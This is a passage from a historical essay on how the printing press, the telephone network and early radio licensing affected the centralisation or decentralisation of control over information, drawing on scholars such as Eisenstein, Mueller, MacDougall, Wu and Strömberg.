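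Technology still mattered. The economist Jared Rubin found that cities with a press by 1500 were more likely than others to become Protestant, and scribes could not have produced pamphlets on that scale, however many of them competed. But printers with identical presses charged different prices and printed different things depending on whether they had a monopoly or faced competition. Their ambitions were much the same, since both monopolists and competitors wanted to make money and keep rivals out. This supports the view that institutions and markets determine what common motives lead to.

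Dittmar found that after printing arrived, the typical Italian professor went from earning about as much as a skilled worker to earning twice as much, and that professors of scientific subjects gained most. Almost all university cities adopted the press early and had several printers, so differences in competition between local printers were not the main cause of these gains.

The Reformation broke the Catholic Church's religious monopoly, but control over religion passed to local authorities more than to ordinary readers. City councils wrote the new laws, and the Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let most German rulers choose the religion of their territories. This decentralised power across Europe, but a prince's subjects could find themselves under closer control than before.

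### Did print make knowledge reliable?

The American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case for the power of the technology itself in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes introduced new mistakes each time they copied a text. A press could give scholars in different countries practically identical pages, tables and maps, and it produced enough copies for a text to survive. An astronomer could compare several authorities, notice that they disagreed, and publish a correction that others could apply to their own copies. Eisenstein thought that being able to compare and build on fixed texts helped make modern science possible.

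Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were not inherently reliable. Printers corrected pages in the middle of a run, so copies of one edition could differ, and pirates reprinted whatever sold. In 1496, according to testimony that Dittmar quotes, Venetian printers were stealing proofs from a competitor's workmen and rushing out the book before its original publisher could finish. Readers therefore had to judge whether to trust the printer and bookseller. Tycho Brahe, one of Eisenstein's main examples of an astronomer who benefited from print, set up a press and paper mill on his island to get his books made properly. In Johns's view, people made print trustworthy through registers, reputations, rules and extensive policing.

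Eisenstein's strongest evidence that printing made copies alike is the errata slip, a printed list of mistakes. It is useful only if hundreds of readers have the same mistakes on the same pages, which was seldom true of manuscripts. Johns is more convincing about trust, because a thousand identical copies of a forgery are no more reliable than one. Somebody still had to vouch for printed copies, and whoever did so gained power. In England, a trade body with a monopoly did most of the vouching.

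### Licensing, languages and official paperwork

At first, European governments interfered little with printing, which fell outside the rules of the craft guilds. Controls multiplied after rulers saw how Luther's supporters had used the press. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, printers' ordinances in German cities typically combined censorship with guild restrictions and labour rules.

England relied on printers' self-interest to control the press. In 1557 Queen Mary granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. With few exceptions, only its members could print. They could search other people's premises and seize illegal books, and a member who entered a title in the Company's register gained the sole right to publish it. The Company policed printing at no expense to the Crown, and in return its leading printers were protected from competition.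 A decree of 1586 confined presses to London, apart from one each in Oxford and Cambridge, and another in 1637 limited the number of master printers to twenty.

Parliament let the last licensing law lapse in 1695, partly because of complaints about the Company's monopoly. Printers soon opened shops in towns such as Bristol, Shrewsbury and Exeter, and by the 1720s about twenty provincial towns had newspapers. The wooden hand press had hardly changed in the meantime. This is a fairly clean example of the change-of-control test, although demand for news was also growing, and the government still prosecuted authors for libel and taxed newspapers from 1712.

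The Catholic Church tried to control reading across borders. In 1559 it issued the Index of Prohibited Books, a list of works that Catholics could not print or read without permission. French authorities also executed some publishers of Protestant books. But *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) points out that Europe's many competing jurisdictions made suppression difficult, because a printer could move to another one. The Index could even help Protestants find books. Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, used it to choose what to buy.

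Within a single country, printing was easier to police than copying by hand. A press was bulky, needed several workers and left recognisable type on the page. Harold Love, a historian of English manuscripts, found that people kept circulating subversive writing by hand long after printing arrived. In seventeenth-century London, handwriting was often a more decentralised way than print to spread dangerous texts.

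Printing also changed which languages had authority. Almost all the earliest printed books were in Latin, but by the late 1500s both popular and scholarly works were appearing in everyday languages. The share of scientific books in those languages rose from 1 to 60 per cent, so readers depended less on people with a Latin education. But printers could not afford a separate edition for every dialect. They favoured forms that many people could understand, often those of a capital or a court, and these gradually became national standards. The political scientist Benedict Anderson argued in *Imagined Communities* (1983) that this helped readers to think of themselves as members of one nation. Power over the written word thus moved from the Latin-reading clergy towards national centres, and regional languages lost influence.

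Much early printing was routine official work. The church ordered indulgence certificates, which promised a reduction in the punishment for sins, and city governments ordered proclamations and forms. These jobs were ideal for printers, who had to print only one side of a sheet and could deliver the whole order to one customer for cash. Printed forms let government officials in every district ask the same questions and issue the same receipts. A press could therefore help a ruler collect taxes while weakening the ruler's control over religious argument.

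### The Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman Empire had printing for more than two centuries before a Muslim opened a press there. David and Samuel ibn Nahmias, Jewish refugees from Spain, printed a Hebrew book of religious law in Istanbul in 1493. Armenians had a press in the city by the 1560s. According to Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, Istanbul's printers eventually produced about 800 works in Hebrew characters. Sultan Ahmed III did not authorise printing in Ottoman Turkish, which used the Arabic script, until 1727. İbrahim Müteferrika ran the new press, which published its first book in 1729.

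Coşgel and colleagues attribute the delay to the risk printing posed to the sultan's revenue. Printing would have made the empire richer and given him more to tax, but it might also have weakened the religious scholars who persuaded people to pay. In the sixteenth century, for example, the empire's chief religious jurist, Ebu's-su'ud, ruled that a tithe, nominally a tenth of the harvest, could lawfully be as much as half if the land could bear it. The scholars' authority rested partly on teaching texts aloud, from master to pupil, and cheap books would have let people learn without them.

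The model puts this trade-off in a formula:

*R* = *A* × *θ* × e^(*γθ*)

Here *R* is the ruler's revenue, *A* is a constant, and *θ* measures how far the ruler lets people use the new technology, with 1 meaning a complete ban. *γ* is negative if using the technology makes people less willing to pay the ruler. Revenue peaks at *θ* = −1/*γ*. Suppose that complete freedom to print corresponds to *θ* = 2 and would double the economy's output, which printing could not have done but which keeps the arithmetic simple. If *γ* is −0.4, revenue would peak at *θ* = 2.5, beyond complete freedom, so the ruler allows every use. If *γ* is −0.8, the peak is at 1.25, so the ruler allows only some uses. If *γ* is −1.2, the peak is at about 0.83, below the value for a complete ban, so the ruler bans the technology. In all three cases, total output would be highest with complete freedom.

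According to this account, most European kings were in a position like the first or second. The papacy had lost much of its influence over them by the 1300s, and universities had already ended the monasteries' control of book production. The model also explains why the Ottomans took up firearms quickly, since guns helped the sultan conquer land and collect taxes. This is a good argument against the old idea that Ottoman rulers disliked new technology in general. Coşgel and colleagues add that by the 1720s a few families dominated the religious hierarchy and its reputation had suffered. Sultans by then relied more on local notables, so they had less to fear from printing.

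The evidence for an Ottoman ban on printing is weak. Many histories report that Bayezid II prohibited printing in 1485 and that Selim I renewed the order in 1515, on pain of death. Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has found the 1485 decree. They infer that printing was seriously restricted from other evidence, including the promise in the 1727 permission that printing would "not again be hidden".

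Blair's *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* (2023) retraces the search by Schwartz, a historian of the Middle East, for four alleged Ottoman bans on printing. Schwartz found surviving decrees for only two, and neither was a ban. One, from 1588, told officials not to hinder European merchants who sold books in Arabic, and the other gave Müteferrika permission to print. André Thevet, a French traveller who knew no Arabic, published the earliest claim of a ban in 1584 and offered no evidence. Luigi Marsigli, an Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner and spoke their language, denied in the late 1600s that any ban existed.

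Schwartz also argues, in the abstract included in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, that asking why the Ottomans did not print means treating Europe's experience as the norm and assuming that print would have transformed Ottoman society. If readers were content with manuscripts, there may have been no great delay to explain.

Events after 1727 give some support to each side. Müteferrika had the sultan's approval but published only seventeen books before he stopped in the early 1740s, and others added sixteen more by the end of the century. If a ban had been holding back a large demand, we would expect more than that. Titleman lists other obstacles, including the difficulty of casting and arranging the joined letters of Arabic script, the prestige of fine manuscripts and competition from cheap ones. But a ruling by the chief religious jurist also barred Müteferrika from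 printing Islamic law, theology and commentary on the Qur'an, probably the subjects with the most buyers. After the government lifted this restriction in 1802 and set up an official newspaper in 1831, output grew quickly, and six new presses published 278 books in about a decade.

Religious scholars also took part in Ottoman printing. The ruling that restricted Müteferrika appointed three judges to check his books for accuracy and a Sufi sheikh to supervise the proofreading. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, shows that scholars later revived and directed presses, edited texts and used the work to advance their careers. This weakens the claim that the clergy defended its monopoly against the press, but it is compatible with the government allowing printing once people it trusted could supervise it.

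Even the date of the first official printing is uncertain. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes poll-tax receipts from the 1690s printed from blocks in Arabic script. The government may have ordered them as part of a tax reform, or forgers may have made them to imitate genuine receipts. If they were official, the state used printing to collect taxes a generation before it authorised the printing of a Turkish book.

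On the evidence so far, Coşgel and colleagues have a plausible account of why sultans might have restricted printing, but Schwartz has undercut the main documentary evidence that they did. Whether or not they did, two centuries of printing in Istanbul produced nothing like the Reformation. The presses served small communities that already had their own religious leaders, and printed books in scripts that most of the sultan's subjects could not read. Schwartz's *Meaningful Mediums* describes how a government printing industry began in Cairo in the 1820s and private firms followed in the 1850s. The order was reversed in Europe, where private firms came first and close government control came later.

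### Strong states in East Asia

China had printed books from carved wooden blocks for centuries before Gutenberg. Between 932 and 953 officials printed the Confucian classics, and later governments used standard editions to prepare candidates for the civil service examinations. This helped a central state recruit administrators who had studied the same texts. Commercial printers also flourished, especially in the sixteenth century, and sold novels, almanacs and examination guides. They needed no expensive type, and could store the blocks and print a few more copies whenever customers wanted them. The state seldom checked books before publication but could punish people severely afterwards. In the 1770s and 1780s the Qianlong emperor had thousands of works destroyed.

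Korea's printing technology was closer to Europe's. The royal court set up a foundry for metal type in 1403, about half a century before Gutenberg's press, and used it mainly to print small editions for officials and scholars. The court owned the type, decided what to print and chose most of the readers, so it held all three layers of control. The comparison with Germany is inexact because Korean printers needed type for thousands of Chinese characters, which made a private foundry much harder to afford.

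## The telephone in the United States and Canada

An American with one telephone in 1905 could often call only people who used the same company, so telephone users had a reason to prefer a single network. Book buyers in sixteenth-century Basel had no similar reason to prefer a single printer, since they could buy from any printer in the city. In 1894 the Bell System, the group of companies that grew out of Alexander Graham Bell's patents, had nearly every telephone in the United States. Its share fell to about half by 1907 and then recovered. By 1939 it had 83 per cent of the telephones and 98 per cent of the long-distance wire, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition*.

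### Independent companies and rival networks

Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and the courts read his patents so broadly that nobody else could legally make one. His company's managers copied the telegraph business, which linked offices in large cities. By 1895 the United States had about 252,000 telephones, or 0.36 for every hundred people, and nine in ten belonged to businesses. Milton Mueller (1994), in *Universal Service in Telephone History*, found that 97 per cent of incorporated places with fewer than 2,500 people had no exchange, the office where operators connected calls.

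The cost of serving small towns does not explain this neglect, because a small switchboard was cheap to make and easy to run. Operators connected every call by hand, and large exchanges needed more complicated signalling and got less work out of each operator. The cost per line therefore tended to rise as an exchange grew.

Bell's two basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and roughly 6,000 independent companies started in the following years. Farmers also strung their own wires and formed cooperatives. By 1907 commercial independents had opened 10,109 exchanges, about ten times as many as Bell had built during its monopoly, and rural groups had set up another 17,702 small systems. The average monthly charge for local service fell by more than half between 1894 and 1900.

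In *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo distinguish two groups of newcomers. Farmers' cooperatives wanted cheap service quickly and were willing to deal with Bell. The larger firms were backed by merchants and bankers, and many of them campaigned against monopoly while hoping to become the new monopolist.

Bell refused to connect its lines to those of the independent telephone companies, and at first the courts did not make it. The larger independents soon refused as well. In Ohio, their association unanimously asked a member to drop a lawsuit that would have forced Bell to connect. The independents had wired many small towns that Bell had ignored, and they did not want Bell's customers to be able to call those towns.

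As a result, more than half of American cities with over 5,000 people had two unconnected telephone systems, an arrangement called dual service. In a typical city with evenly matched companies, about 12 per cent of users, mostly businesses, paid for both. Suppose a town has 1,000 subscribers, of whom 440 use only Bell, 440 use only the independent company and 120 use both. A household with a Bell telephone can call 559 of the other 999, while a shop with both telephones can call all of them. About 39 per cent of the possible pairs of subscribers cannot call each other. If the 120 gave up their second telephones, the figure would rise to about half, so businesses were paying for much of the contact between the two networks.

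The Hotel Oregon in Portland had 45 Bell telephones in its public areas and another company's telephones in its 400 bedrooms. Guests had to walk to the lobby or a hallway to call anybody on Bell's network, although the two switchboards stood in the same room. Bell refused to connect them and offered instead to put a second telephone in every bedroom. The hotel's owners complained to the state's railroad commission, which ordered the companies to exchange calls at three and a half cents a call.

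Dual service also had advantages. Each company could attract customers by signing up people its rival didn't serve, so both installed cheap shared lines and sought out farmers. In some cities Bell cut its charge to a dollar a month or to nothing. In Indianapolis, a business paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 other subscribers. After a competitor arrived, a business could pay $94 for both services and reach 21,000.

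Mueller argues that the refusal to connect networks, and not just competition, drove this expansion. If the networks had been connected, independents could have undercut Bell in cities it had already wired, and their customers could have called everywhere else over Bell's lines. Neither side would have gained much by reaching a remote village first. A Bell official admitted in 1909 that the company had built exchanges and lines "that we ought not to have constructed" except to make its service more valuable than its rival's. By 1920, 39 per cent of American farms had a telephone, compared with 30 per cent of all households. In Iowa, 86 per cent of farms had one. Mueller's argument is plausible but hard to test, because no similar region had competing companies that connected their networks from the start.

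### What "universal service" first meant

In 1907 the Morgan banking group gained control of AT&T, Bell's parent company, and Theodore Vail returned as its president. His slogan was "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". *Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997) shows that Vail meant a single, centrally managed system through which every subscriber could call every other. Regulators and many historians later took universal service to mean an affordable telephone in every home, and credited a subsidised monopoly with achieving it. But the subsidies came after 1965, when about four-fifths of households already had telephones.

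Vail's argument relied on the network effect. He pointed out that people sometimes need to call somebody they had never thought of calling, so they cannot choose in advance which half of the town to be able to reach. In his view, two unconnected companies did not really compete, because neither offered a substitute for the other's list of subscribers. He also opposed making rivals connect their networks, because he thought small companies would benefit from a large network they had not paid to build, and a mixture of systems would be hard to coordinate. He was willing to let government commissions regulate prices and service in return for a monopoly.

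The independents replied that businesses already advertised in several newspapers to reach a whole town, and nobody proposed a newspaper monopoly to save them the expense. Competing papers had increased readership and lowered the price of advertisements. This answer was reasonable while networks were growing fast, but it weakened as more daily business came to depend on the telephone.

Accepting regulation also suited AT&T. *The Competitive Years*, a history of American telephone policy, quotes a 1906 document in which Vail passed on an adviser's opinion that the company could get "much less onerous" terms by agreeing to public control before anybody forced it to. The history also reports that between 1910 and 1920, thirty-one states set up commissions to regulate telephone companies. These commissions generally favoured a single network, usually Bell's.

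Meanwhile, Bell had become more willing to connect with independents that did not compete with it. From 1901 it let them use its lines if they refused to connect with its local rivals, and in 1908 Vail extended the policy. By 1909 these companies supplied 41 per cent of Bell's telephone connections in the South. Mueller concludes that this selective connection hurt the independent movement more than Bell's earlier refusal to connect had. Each exchange that joined Bell made the rival network less useful to everyone still on it. In upstate New York, for example, Utica's independent subscribers lost their link to the Albany area after Bell bought the independent exchange in Auburn and signed up others along the route.

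Many historians have instead credited Bell's superior long-distance lines, but about 95 per cent of calls went less than fifty miles. The independent company in Los Angeles kept half of the city's subscribers for years without a connection to San Francisco. The historian Robert MacDougall argues in *Long Lines* (2011) that the long-distance network mattered mainly for organisational and political reasons. Bell's regional companies had considerable autonomy before 1910, and the need to run a national network gave AT&T's leaders a technical justification for controlling these companies and defeating the independents. If MacDougall is right, the technology contributed to centralisation partly by giving managers a good argument for it.

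### The Kingsbury Commitment and the Willis-Graham Act

By 1913 AT&T faced antitrust lawsuits and proposals for the government to take over the telephone system. That December its vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the attorney general promising that AT&T would stop buying competing telephone companies, let independent companies use its long-distance lines, and sell its stake in Western Union, the main telegraph company. These promises are known as the Kingsbury Commitment.

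The offer of connections was worth little. It covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart and added ten cents to the normal charge for each call. The independents' customers could call Bell's customers but could not receive calls from them. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent company accepted these terms.

Some historians think better of the promise to stop buying rivals. Decherney and colleagues point to a steep fall in the number of telephones Bell bought, and conclude that the Commitment did restrain it. According to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*, Bell bought about 136,000 telephones from other companies in 1912, 19,000 in 1913 and between 23,000 and 35,000 in each of the next three years. But most of the fall came before Kingsbury sent his letter on 19 December 1913. Bell had already postponed or abandoned purchases because of a letter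 Vail wrote in August 1912. The threat of prosecution therefore probably did more to stop Bell at first than the Commitment did, although the Commitment may have kept purchases low afterwards.

Purchases rose to about 132,000 in 1917. By then the market was nearly saturated, so the independents had to win customers from Bell instead of signing up first-time customers, and many preferred to sell or to exchange territory. That year the Justice Department agreed to let Bell buy competitors if it sold an equal number of telephones elsewhere. These swaps barely changed national market shares but ended competition in the towns involved.

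The federal government then ran the telephone system from August 1918 to August 1919 because of the First World War. Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, wanted a unified service like the post and approved thirty-four mergers of competing systems. In 1921 the Willis-Graham Act exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, approved them. The commission approved 271 of the 274 requests it received up to 1934.

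Bell's share of American telephones rose from 64 per cent in 1921 to 83 per cent fourteen years later. In that time it bought about 1.1 million telephones and sold about 150,000. The country already had nearly 14 million in 1921, so these purchases explain only part of the rise, and Bell's own exchanges must also have grown faster than those of the independents.

### Why users and officials accepted one network

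Some of the best evidence for network effects comes from western New York, where the independent Federal Telephone Company competed with Bell in Buffalo and Jamestown. Federal lost customers in Buffalo, where Bell had nearly three times as many subscribers, even though Federal advertised its lower rates and local ownership and installed fast automatic switching. Its share grew in Jamestown, where it had more subscribers than Bell. Because the same company operated in both places, its management and ideals are unlikely to explain the difference. Federal's president concluded that people wanted a single service, and the companies traded territories, with Bell taking Buffalo and the independents taking Jamestown and Rochester.

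Mueller (1989), in *The Telephone War*, attributes the telephone monopoly to what users gained from reaching everybody through one subscription, rather than to lower production costs. Merging the networks seldom led to lower prices. In Buffalo, one of the largest users, a telegraph company, calculated that its telephone bill would triple. Businesses lost the option of a cheap shared line, and the cheapest household service now allowed only 600 calls a year before extra charges. Medium-sized businesses that had been paying for two telephones gained most and were among the loudest supporters of the mergers.

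In 1916, a student asked people in Los Angeles whether they were ever troubled by being unable to reach somebody on the other network. All fifty businessmen and 96 per cent of professional men said yes, but a third of the housewives said no. The sample was small, and Mueller notes that nobody knows how the student chose it. Even so, the results fit the wider pattern in which business groups led the campaigns against dual service.

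Mueller describes the merger of the two Los Angeles networks as a public choice, but voters had preferred to keep the companies separate and connect them. In April 1914 the city's engineer estimated that an office to pass calls between the two companies would cost $400,000 to build and $500,000 to $600,000 a year to run. The running cost would have been about a third of the companies' combined revenue, or roughly $4 to $5 a year for each telephone in the region, which was expensive but perhaps not impossible. Mueller says the engineer's report effectively ended the idea of connecting the networks, but fourteen months later voters supported compulsory connection by 63,194 to 14,921. The city instead made Bell merge with its rival by refusing to renew its franchise, and the combined company, which Bell owned, opened in 1917.

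Sixty-three per cent of Kentucky voters approved a constitutional amendment in 1917 that allowed telephone companies to merge. Five years earlier, a Bell executive had predicted that the rivals would have to operate separately "until the people there get tired of two systems". Bell could have relieved some of the inconvenience by connecting its lines to its rivals' lines, but that would have weakened its case for a merger. The vote shows that people preferred one network to two unconnected ones, but not how many would have preferred two connected companies, because the amendment did not offer that choice.

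Mueller gives four reasons why officials usually rejected connection between telephone companies. They thought small companies would live off the investment of larger ones, and that companies which depended on each other would stop competing. They also feared that different equipment would not work well together and that linking the exchanges would cost too much. These were serious objections, but regulators sometimes protected a monopoly even where a newcomer offered better terms. The village of New Washington, Ohio, supported a proposed telephone company that promised lower rates, but the state commission refused permission because it wanted one regulated company in each place.

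### Canada and Europe

Differences between countries give some idea of how much depended on the technology itself. In 1905 Indiana had one telephone for every twelve people, and Ontario had one for every ninety. MacDougall recalls in *The People's Telephone and the Internet Today* that experts at the time concluded that Indiana's farmers wanted telephones and Ontario's did not. He attributes the difference instead to local laws, patent suits, regulators' decisions and the companies' responses to them.

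Towns controlled the streets where companies needed to put their poles, and many in the American Midwest used this power to bargain with Bell or to help its local rivals. In 1890 Muncie, Indiana, ordered all telephone poles removed from the part of its centre where Bell had its switching office. According to Reason's *The Secret History of the Telephone Network*, the council gave way after Bell promised free service to the mayor, the fire chief and every schoolhouse. Most Canadian cities did less to encourage competitors, and the federal government in Ottawa hoped that the telephone would help unify the country. This helped Bell keep its monopoly in central Canada.

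Fischer (2015), in *Robert MacDougall, The people's network*, objects that the Midwest's many prosperous farmers may explain much of its enthusiasm for telephones. MacDougall did not statistically separate the effects of income and politics. The gap between Indiana and Ontario is more than sevenfold, so wealth would need to have a very large effect to explain all of it, but how much wealth and politics each contributed remains uncertain.

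MacDougall, in *The People's Telephone*, calls the outcomes ironic, because American hostility to a national network ended in consolidation while Canada's national ambitions led to a patchwork of provincial systems. Canada had seven large regional systems, some publicly owned, which exchanged calls with dozens of small ones. They agreed on common standards without a single national owner, an arrangement Vail had said could not work. Most customers still had only one local company to choose from, so the Canadian case is better evidence against the need for a national monopoly than against the need for a local one.

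Most European governments did not wait for competition. Germany's post office ran the telephone from the start, France bought out its private network in 1889, and the British Post Office took over most of the remaining private system in 1912. Mueller compares telephones per hundred people:

| Year | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1895 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 1902 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 1912 | 8.8 | 0.7 |

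The United States was also richer than most of Europe, so competition does not explain the whole difference. But the American lead was small in 1895, before the independents had spread, and very large by 1912.

Fischer thinks the spread of national monopolies across the West supports the view that the telephone was a natural monopoly, meaning an industry that one company can serve better than several. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because many of those governments already owned the telegraph and had its revenue to protect. They took over the telephone or restricted private companies before anybody could find out whether rivals would survive. Network effects probably explain why people everywhere wanted to reach one another, and in Buffalo they strongly favoured the larger of two unconnected companies. But they do not explain why a government should own the network, or why two connected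 companies could not share it.

Fischer also compares the telephone with the car industry, where many early manufacturers gave way to a few large ones. Drivers do not need the same make of car as their friends, so an industry can consolidate without the kind of network effect that telephones have. This weakens both MacDougall's case that politics made the difference and any argument for network effects based on consolidation alone.

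### The break-up of AT&T and compulsory connection

In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle a federal antitrust case. The local companies became seven regional firms, and AT&T kept its long-distance business, where it already competed with MCI, which had built a microwave radio network. Decherney and colleagues describe how the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repeatedly sided with AT&T against such rivals until the courts overruled it.

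Each regional firm served a different part of the country, so the break-up did not create competition between them. A household in Chicago could still get local service from only one. But these firms now had to connect their customers to competing long-distance companies on equal terms, and long-distance prices eventually fell to a few cents a minute. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 also required local companies to connect with competitors in their own areas.

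By then mobile and cable companies could reach homes without the old telephone wires. The United States had more than 277 million mobile subscriptions by the end of 2008, over twice the number of landlines. Because the networks were connected, even a new mobile company's first customer could call Bell's customers. An independent company in Buffalo could not have offered that in 1916. The law could therefore undo much of the monopoly with help from new technology, but these events do not show that it could have done so as well with the equipment of 1916.

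Making companies connect also gave officials more to decide. Mueller points out that regulators had to set connection charges, manage telephone numbers and even specify how many seconds a company could take to process a call. Centralised regulation was therefore part of the reason ownership became less centralised. Mueller also warns that a company has less reason to extend its network if rivals can use it cheaply. This may matter more in places that have no network yet than in a country where almost everybody has a telephone.

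### Wu's Cycle

In *The Master Switch* (2010), the legal scholar Tim Wu found the same pattern in the telephone, radio, film and other information industries, and called it the Cycle. A new technology first attracts amateurs and small businesses with hopes of a better society. Customers then tire of poor or unreliable service, and established companies feel threatened. A powerful businessman, often with the government's help, takes control and brings in a period of order and high quality. The industry stays closed until new inventions or competitors open it again. For the telephone, Wu saw one turn of the Cycle in the rise and fall of the independents, another in the break-up of AT&T, and a third in the 1996 law and the mergers that followed.

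The history of the independents broadly fits the outline, but Decherney and colleagues show that the details fit less well. Many independents were never committed to openness and later supported consolidation. The federal government also pursued consolidation for its own reasons, and Vail had to promise Burleson that he would cooperate in order to keep his job during the wartime takeover. The meaning of openness also changed. Around 1900 it meant that a second company could compete for local customers, while in 1984 it meant that other firms could sell long-distance service and equipment through a local company that kept its monopoly.

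The sociologist Paul Starr, writing in The American Prospect, objected that Wu never explains what causes the Cycle. Wu presents it sometimes as a law of history, sometimes as a feature of capitalism and sometimes as specific to information industries. His examples come from the United States in the twentieth century, and Starr argues that the pattern does not appear reliably elsewhere or in industries such as book publishing. English printing is a good counterexample, since the trade opened up when licensing ended in 1695, without any new invention.

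If Wu's Cycle were regular, the telephone industry should have closed again after 1984. Wu thought it had, because the regional companies merged and one of them bought AT&T in 2005. Lee, in *The Cycle that Wasn't*, replied that customers had more choice than at any time in the twentieth century, since they could also use mobile phones, cable companies or internet services such as Skype. The market has since become more concentrated, and T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint in 2020 left three main national mobile networks. It is still far less concentrated than when one company had 83 per cent of the country's telephones.

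Wu also claimed that the structure of an industry determines how freely people can speak through it. The telephone is poor evidence for this. Starr notes that the Bell monopoly, though its ownership was highly centralised, did not reduce free expression, because common-carrier rules required the company to serve customers and carry their calls without discrimination. The same rules gave less protection to people who wanted to change the equipment. In 1955 the FCC let AT&T forbid customers to use the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private, and its maker had to go to court to get the decision reversed.

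## Radio in the United States, Germany and Rwanda

The Bell monopoly owned the telephone wires but had to carry its customers' conversations. Radio stations had no such duty, and most people could take part only by listening, so whoever ran a station decided what thousands of households heard. In the United States in the early 1920s, clubs, churches, colleges and trade unions all opened stations, as did companies that wanted publicity for their main business. McChesney (1991), in *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy*, counts well over 200 non-profit stations on the air in 1925, about two-fifths of the total. The Benton Institute's *From AM radio to satellite TV* puts their share in 1926 at more than half, and classes only 4.3 per cent of stations as commercial broadcasters. On either count, hardly anybody yet made a living by selling airtime.

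### How the networks took over

In 1926 a federal court ruled that the secretary of commerce, who issued radio licences, had no authority to add his own conditions to them. According to the Federal Judicial Center, stations could then ignore the limits on their frequency, power and hours. About 200 new stations opened, the combined power of all stations rose by 75 per cent, and many stations drowned out one another's signals.

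Congress rushed through the Radio Act in February 1927 to restore order. It created the Federal Radio Commission and told it to favour stations that served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", but gave no other guidance on choosing between applicants. Three commissioners with close ties to commercial broadcasting worked out a plan in unpublicised meetings with broadcasters and engineers. Their General Order 40, issued in August 1928, moved almost every station to a new frequency. It reserved 40 of the 90 channels for powerful stations, each with a channel to itself nationwide. The other 600 or so stations had to share the remaining 50 channels at much lower power, and those in the same region often had to broadcast at different times of day.

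Licences lasted only three months, and anybody could apply for a station's frequency when its licence ran out. The Commission usually divided the hours between the applicants and gave most of the hours to the one it thought worthier. A college station that lost its evening hours to a commercial rival found it harder to raise money for better equipment, and its poor equipment then counted against it at the next renewal. The Commission could therefore get rid of many stations without refusing them a licence.

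The two national networks, NBC and CBS, had 44 affiliated stations in 1927, about 6 per cent of the total. By 1931 they had 30 per cent of the stations and, allowing for transmitter power and hours on the air, nearly 70 per cent of American broadcasting. The number of non-profit stations fell by more than two-thirds between 1927 and 1933, and in 1934 they supplied 2 per cent of broadcasting time. The change broadly fits Wu's Cycle, and the government did much to close the industry.

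In 1929 the Commission defended its choices by arguing that companies seeking a profit would broadcast whatever the public wanted, whereas "propaganda" stations, its term for those run by educators, churches and other groups, mainly wanted to spread their own views. It said there were too few channels for every such group to have one, so they should ask commercial stations for airtime. One educator replied that they had tried this for a decade and found it unworkable.

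### Scarce frequencies or licensing rules?

Two nearby transmitters on the same frequency spoil each other's signals, and the interference of 1926 showed that somebody had to limit the number of stations. Some applicants therefore had to lose, but scarcity does not explain why most of the losers were colleges, churches and unions. The Commission could have put several low-power stations in distant cities on each of the 40 reserved channels, although this would have left some remote farms with poor reception.

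Congress also considered reserving channels for non-profit broadcasters. A bill considered from 1931 to 1933 would have set aside 15 per cent of channels, and a 1934 amendment would have set aside 25 per cent, but the Senate rejected the amendment by 42 votes to 23. Either measure would have kept many more non-profit stations on the air, even though spectrum would have remained just as scarce. Britain and Canada studied the question through independent commissions and chose to develop non-commercial broadcasting. But Britain gave its service to a single national broadcaster, so departing from the American rules did not necessarily decentralise broadcasting.

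Money would probably have helped the networks under neutral rules too. In 1925 the Department of Commerce stopped issuing new licences, so newcomers had to buy existing stations, and the *Chicago Tribune* could afford stations that the Chicago Federation of Labor could not. A network could also share the cost of one programme among dozens of stations, an economy of scale that no college could match. The licensing rules probably made the shift faster and more complete. Ismail (2010), a lawyer at the Commission's successor, the FCC, similarly credits the Commission with helping to create commercial networks, but "at the cost of achieving diversity" (quoted by Radio Survivor).

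The scarcity of frequencies later became a legal argument for letting the government regulate what broadcasters say. The Supreme Court accepted it in 1943 and 1969. ITIF's *Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements* (2026), a filing by a technology policy think tank, argues that a limited supply of spectrum does not justify weaker protection for free speech. The economist Ronald Coase objected in 1959 that land and labour are also scarce, and that people usually allocate them by buying and selling. His objection is a good reason to doubt that scarcity requires officials to choose who broadcasts. But selling frequencies to the highest bidder in 1928 probably would not have saved the college stations.

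### Listeners and New Deal relief

Listeners gained political influence even as fewer organisations controlled what was broadcast. Strömberg (2004), in *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, found that American counties with more radio listeners received more money from a major relief programme of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression. The programme distributed $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935 and supported more than 20 million people at its peak. The federal government made grants to the states, and governors divided the money among counties.

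The argument is that voters can reward politicians only for policies they have heard about. A politician who promised farm subsidies in the early 1920s might have won few extra votes, because many farmers did not get a daily newspaper and would not have heard the promise. Ten years later, the politician could make the same promise on the radio, and farmers could reward whoever kept it. Radio might also raise turnout, giving politicians another reason to please places with many listeners.

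Strömberg's earlier draft, *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (1999), gives estimates from about 3,000 county-level observations. Radio ownership ranged from 5 per cent of households in Mississippi to 63 per cent in New Jersey. After allowing for income, unemployment, education and other differences, each additional percentage point of households with a radio was associated with 0.62 per cent more relief spending. Of this, 0.55 per cent came from the direct effect of better-informed voters and 0.07 per cent from higher turnout. If a county where 30 per cent of households had radios received $100,000, an otherwise identical county in the same state where 40 per cent had them would receive about $106,000.

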